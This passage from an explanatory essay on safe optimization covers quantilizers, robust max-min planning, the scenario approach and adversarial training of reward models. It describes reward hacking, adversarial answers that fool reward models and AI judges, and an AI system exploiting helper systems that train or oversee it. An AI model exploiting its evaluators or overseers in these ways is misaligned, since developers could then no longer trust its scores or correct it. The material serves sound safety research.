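For any limit 1/q on that ratio, the system gets the highest average score by giving the top-ranked options as much probability as the limit allows, which makes it a quantilizer. The choice must be random because Nature has only a limited amount of error to distribute and does not know which option the system will draw. If the system always picked the same one-in-a-million option, Nature could put all the error there.

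The result assumes that the proxy never underrates an option. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, dropped this assumption and supposed that the designer knows only the net error under D. The proxy could then overrate the top tenth enormously and underrate everything else, with a net error of zero. If underrating has no limit, only imitation has a guarantee. If it can reach at most c points, the quantilizer's guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q. In the table above, allowing one point of underrating would lower the guarantee at q = 0.1 from 9.4 to 0.4. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, avoids the problem by counting only the proxy's overrating. This restores the original bound but requires the designer to measure overrating separately.

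Carey shows that if underrating has no limit but overrating cannot exceed c points, either imitating or maximizing gives the best guarantee, and no quantilizer in between does better. A designer therefore has to know something about the direction of the errors before choosing q.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with human demonstrations:

- In a driving task, the car had to reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right.
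- A one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward.
- In a pinball game, the proxy was the ordinary score, and the true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers.

In all three tasks, a system trained to maximize the proxy earned a high proxy reward but a low true reward, and the quantilizers did better. The hopping quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than a system that imitated all the demonstrations, but the driving and pinball quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Only pinball met the conditions for the theoretical guarantee. A shortage of data may have contributed to the worse results, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball demonstrations is only about four games.

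### Long sequences of choices

A limit on each decision may not limit a plan. Suppose a system makes ten decisions and quantilizes each at q = 0.1. Each decision can make an unusual action ten times as likely, so a particular sequence of ten actions can become ten billion times as likely. This matters little if each action does its harm separately, because the expected total harm still rises by a factor of at most ten. But if ten harmless-looking changes together switch off a safety system, the tenfold limit on each one gives almost no protection. The system could quantilize complete plans instead, which restores the 1/q bound for the whole sequence but leaves much less room to improve each step.

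Kosoy worked out a version for environments with a finite number of states, each of which may carry an unknown penalty. It compares the share of time that the new policy and the reference policy spend in each state. If the reference policy spends 1% of its time in some state and the new policy spends 5%, a penalty there counts five times as much. Kosoy's worst case depends on the highest such ratio, whereas the penalty of Liu and colleagues depends on how much the ratio varies. An algorithm can find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem, but it needs a full list of the states and of how actions lead from one to another, which nobody has for an agent that works on the open internet.

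*Quantilization*, a wiki entry on the method, calls it more a theoretical tool than a practical design. A designer who built a quantilizer would be constantly tempted to lower q, because each small reduction raises the score and seems to add little risk. A quantilizer may also produce an optimizer that is not a quantilizer. If people in the reference distribution write an optimizing program 1% of the time, and those programs score best, a 0.01-quantilizer will write one every time.

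### Is the worst case realistic?

The hidden cost rises by the full factor of 1/q only if all of it lies in the top fraction. This would be a very pessimistic assumption for an arbitrary cost. Jeremy Gillen, who also works on AI alignment, has argued that the assumption suits errors in a proxy, because overrating an option moves it up the ranking. A search for high scores therefore brings the actual loss closer to the bound.

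For example, suppose the proxy overrates one option in 1,000 by 10 points, so that k = 0.01, and those options outrank all the others. A 0.1-quantilizer loses 0.1 points on average, the most the bound allows. Picking from the same reference distribution without using the scores would lose 0.01 points on average. At q = 0.001, the quantilizer picks only overrated options and loses 10 points every time, which is again the most the bound allows. Nature is still an imaginary adversary here, but the worst case it could choose matches the effect of selection pressure.

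Gillen would set q according to how reliable the designer's knowledge of the value function has proved on held-out cases, rather than by hand. In some of his simulated examples, the best policy differed from a quantilizer by also cutting off the very top of the ranking, where the estimates were too noisy to be useful.

Gillen was not satisfied with the adversary as an explanation. A search that maximizes true value plus error resembles a game in which Nature controls the error, but the resemblance does not explain why a designer should prepare for the worst error in the set. His intuition was that, under slightly different assumptions, always choosing the option at the 99th percentile should be fine, with no randomness. A designer who knew how true values and errors were distributed could calculate the best percentile and always choose the option there. But small mistakes about those distributions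 can change the answer considerably.

Almost any method of restraining a search solves some max-min problem, so such a derivation does not set quantilizers apart. The derivation's value depends mainly on how closely its set of errors resembles the errors the proxy actually makes.

### An agent that does not look for high scores

Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued in 2022 that designers should not build agents whose aim is to find plans that an evaluator scores highly. They compare a child who wants to work hard and behave well with one who wants his mother to judge that he does. The two act alike at first. As the second child learns more about his mother, he notices that she rates a plan slightly higher if it puts him near a gym teacher she likes. Eventually he looks for whatever would make her give the highest possible rating. The first child has no reason to look for such a plan, even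 though he is just as able to find one.

Turner and Baker also asked where a quantilizer's reference distribution and threshold should come from. If the distribution made every plan equally likely, there might be no top fraction that was both useful and safe. Gillen answered that the reference distribution could be a model of human behavior, and that the designer's uncertainty about the value function determines the threshold. He agreed that a uniform distribution over plans would work badly, because finding a useful plan would take a lot of optimization.

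On the larger question, Gillen replied that any useful agent must do something equivalent to optimizing against an internal evaluator, and that Turner and Baker had offered no concrete alternative. Turner pointed him to other essays that describe an alternative. Gillen withdrew the passage but said he probably still didn't understand the distinction.

Turner and Baker's argument is about what a trained agent aims for, and they explicitly set aside the use of an evaluator in training. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning favor overrated answers whether or not the language model aims for a high score. Developers who trained an agent like the first child with a flawed reward model would therefore still need protection against their own search.

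### When the truth lies outside the set

Globalized robustness extends the max-min guarantee beyond the uncertainty set and lets it weaken with distance:

f(x, u) ≥ g − α × (distance from u to U), for every possible u.

Here g is the value the plan guarantees inside the set, and α is the amount it may lose for each unit of distance outside.

With the narrower cost range of 8.5 to 11.5 euros, the delivery firm carries all 100 loads itself for a guaranteed profit of 850 euros. Each euro of cost per load above 11.5 then reduces profit by 100 euros, so a cost of 16 leaves the firm with 400. If the firm limits that loss to 30 euros, it can carry only 30 loads itself. Its guaranteed profit within the range falls to 815 euros, but at a cost of 16 it still earns 680.

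A related method, robust satisficing, starts with a target. The firm might require a profit of 900 euros if its estimate of 10 is correct, and choose the plan that loses the least per euro of error. It must carry at least 50 loads itself to reach 900, and carrying exactly 50 loses the least. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, prove that under common convexity assumptions, satisficing always has a solution that is also an ordinary max-min solution for an uncertainty set of some size. In this example the set runs from 8 to 12, and every plan guarantees exactly 800 euros over that range. By choosing a target, the firm therefore indirectly chooses the size of the set.

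### Predictions without usable error bounds

Kurtz and van Parys are concerned with what they call wild predictions. A neural network may usually be accurate even though its best provable error bound is vastly larger than its typical error. If the designer makes the uncertainty set as large as that bound requires, the max-min guarantee becomes useless. A set based on typical errors gives a better guarantee, but nobody can say whether it contains the truth.

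Their method considers every possible size γ of the prediction error instead of assuming one. For each γ, there is a best worst-case result that a designer could achieve by knowing γ in advance. The method measures how far a plan falls short of that result at every γ, and picks the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest.

Suppose the delivery firm's true cost may differ from the estimate of 10 euros by up to 5 euros. If the firm carries x loads and the error is at most γ, its lowest profit is 800 + (2 − γ)x.

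| Plan | Lowest profit, γ = 0 | Lowest profit, γ = 2 | Lowest profit, γ = 5 | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 loads in own trucks | 1,000 | 800 | 500 | 300 |
| 40 loads in own trucks | 880 | 800 | 680 | 120 |
| No loads in own trucks | 800 | 800 | 800 | 200 |
| Best plan for each γ | 1,000 | 800 | 800 | 0 |

Carrying 40 loads falls short by 120 euros both when the estimate is exact and when the error is as large as possible, and by less in between. No other plan keeps the shortfall this small at every error size. A designer can also let the permitted shortfall grow with γ.

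This differs from minimax regret, which compares a plan with the best choice under each individual parameter value, including very favorable ones. Kurtz and van Parys give an example in which a firm must place a service hub without knowing exactly where its customers will be. At every level of error, the minimax regret location had a higher worst-case cost than the location chosen by trusting the prediction. Their method compares one worst case with another, so at some level of error it must do at least as well as trusting the prediction.

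They tested the method on a purchasing problem with 50 items of uncertain cost, using 25 combinations of problems and simulated data sets. Ordinary robust optimization performed best on new data when its uncertainty sets were so small that they contained none of the test scenarios or even any training points, so the formal guarantees never applied, although the plans were good.

With normally distributed costs, most versions of the new method achieved a better combination of average and worst-case cost than the alternatives. Satisficing came close but was sensitive to the target. With heavy-tailed costs, the versions that allowed the shortfall to grow quickly had nearly the best average cost, but a higher worst-case cost than most of the other methods. The new method took about six seconds on average with normal costs, compared with a second or less for most of the alternatives. Kurtz and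 van Parys do not promise that the largest shortfall will be small, and if no plan does well at every error size, the method can only show that none does.

This approach can help only if the set V of admissible value functions has a suitable measure of distance. Suppose a designer enlarges V to include every function that differs from a member of V by at most γ at every option. Each option's lowest score then falls by γ, so the ranking stays the same. With γ = 2, option E's lowest score falls from 9 to 7 and option C's from 7 to 5, and the max-min rule still chooses E, whose true value is −50. Using a range of γ does not change the choice either, because at any given γ all the options' lowest scores fall by the same amount.

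To move E below C, the designer must allow larger errors for unfamiliar options than for familiar ones. The quantilizer's set does this by allowing an error of up to k/D(x), and the smoothness bound does it by letting errors grow with distance from the nearest checked option. The protection depends on whether E counts as unfamiliar.

### Samples that keep pace with the search

A designer can also make the uncertainty set larger when the search has more freedom. In the scenario approach, which Marco Campi and Simone Garatti helped develop, the designer draws N scenarios at random and chooses the plan whose worst result across them is best. The theory gives an upper bound on the probability that a new scenario will give that plan a worse result than any in the sample.

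Suppose an investor divides a sum of money among ten funds. The shares must add up to one, so only nine can be chosen freely, and the guaranteed return is the tenth decision variable. In a convex problem with d decision variables (here, d = 10), there are at most d scenarios that would change the solution if removed individually.

The simplest form of the guarantee follows from symmetry. Imagine solving the problem with N + 1 scenarios, the last of which is new. The new scenario can break the guarantee based on the other N only if it is one of the d or fewer that hold the larger solution in place. All N + 1 come from the same source, so the probability of this is at most

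d/(N + 1).

With 999 scenarios and ten variables, next month's return will fall below the guaranteed one with a probability of at most 1%.

That probability is an average over possible samples, and an unlucky sample could leave the investor with a riskier portfolio. Campi and Garatti proved a stronger result. The probability of drawing a sample whose plan fails more than a fraction ε of the time is at most the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε.

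| Decision variables | Scenarios for an average failure probability of at most 1% | Scenarios for 99% confidence that the plan fails at most 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 90 |
| 10 | 999 | about 370 |
| 100 | 9,999 | about 2,500 |

The guarantee holds for the plan the search selects, however many portfolios it compared and whatever the distribution of returns. The earlier simultaneous guarantees depended on the number of options, but this one depends on the number of variables, because that number limits how closely the search can fit a plan to its sample.

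This protection depends on convexity and a moderate number of variables. Training a language model is not a convex problem, and it involves billions of variables. Even if the theorem applied, a million variables would require about 20 million scenarios for the guarantee in the last column.

The scenarios must also come from the source that will supply the real case. A designer could treat learned value functions as scenarios, draw thousands from the same training process, and choose the option whose lowest score is highest. The theorem would then limit the probability that another function from that process scores the option below that minimum. If the process always produces functions that give E a 9, the guarantee will hold for every new function from the process but fail for v*.

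### Searching for mistakes on purpose

A designer can search for options that the current functions score wrongly and use them to correct the set, instead of drawing more functions at random. If people saw option E and judged it worth −50, the designer could remove or retrain every function that gave it a 9. The max-min rule would then choose C again.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated this kind of search. They trained a language model to write answers that a target reward model scored above its average for ordinary answers but a second reward model scored very low. The training reward was the target's score minus 8 to 12 times the second model's score. They kept the answers for which the two models' scores differed by an unusually large amount.

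Bukharin and colleagues paired each of these answers with an ordinary one and labeled the ordinary answer as preferred. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original human comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked.

They also attacked three large reward models that ranked near the top of a public benchmark. An attack counted as successful if the target model scored the adversarial answer above the ordinary one and a separate judge ranked them the other way.

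| Reward model attacked | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Success, Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The first reward model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the question, the second to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. When Bukharin and colleagues instead trained a language model on each reward model's score for three times the best number of steps, human judges found an error in only 18% to 24% of cases. This undirected selection pressure exposed some errors, but an opponent built to find them exposed errors far more often.

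Adversarial training made later optimization safer. Language models trained with the corrected reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as models trained with ordinary ones. Their best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that further training did less harm. The process took about three times as much computing as standard training. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar.

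In the experiments, disagreement was informative mainly among adversarial answers, where its correlation with quality, as measured by a larger reward model, was −0.70. Among ordinary answers the correlation was only −0.05. A penalty on disagreement would therefore have added mostly noise in the ordinary range, while strong disagreement was good evidence that an answer was bad.

The method looks for answers that one reward model scores high and another scores low, but the max-min rule over those two models would already tend to reject such answers. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss a bad answer that every reward model in V rates highly. Option E is such an answer. The attacks hardly transferred from one large reward model to another, which suggests that the models did not share many of the errors the attacks found.

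A failed attack also shows only that this particular attacker found no errors. Bukharin and colleagues searched for errors with an eight-billion-parameter language model, and a more capable system may later find some that it missed.

### Judges outside the set

A shared error shows up only in judgments from outside V, such as people's judgments of the attacks on the large reward models. Another AI model is a less reliable judge than people are. Llama 405B recognized only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model as successful, while people recognized 83%. Bukharin and colleagues warn that adversarial answers may fool AI judges too.

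An outside judge can also lose its independence. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by the research organization FAR AI, considers AI systems that help train or oversee a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit such a helper if it is trained on the helper's output, or if it understands its own situation well enough to recognize the helper's purpose. Exploitation is less likely when the main system is optimized for a goal largely independent of the helper's output, as with an interpretability tool that inspects the main system for signs of unwanted goals. The danger also grows with the main system's abilities and the computing power available for developing an exploit.

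Even a judge whose output never enters training can come under selection pressure, because rerunning the search after each rejection makes the judge part of the search. Suppose the judge catches 90% of the bad options it sees, so a single bad option has a 10% chance of getting through. If the designer reruns the search after every rejection, and each run presents a new bad option with an independent 10% chance of getting through, the probability that one gets through within 22 tries is about 90%.

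The designer can avoid this by treating a rejection as evidence about V. If the lowest value that any member of V gave an option was 9, and people judge it to be worth −50, every member of V was wrong about it. Running the search again with the same V would leave that error and any similar ones in place, and the next option to pass might be one that people overrate too.
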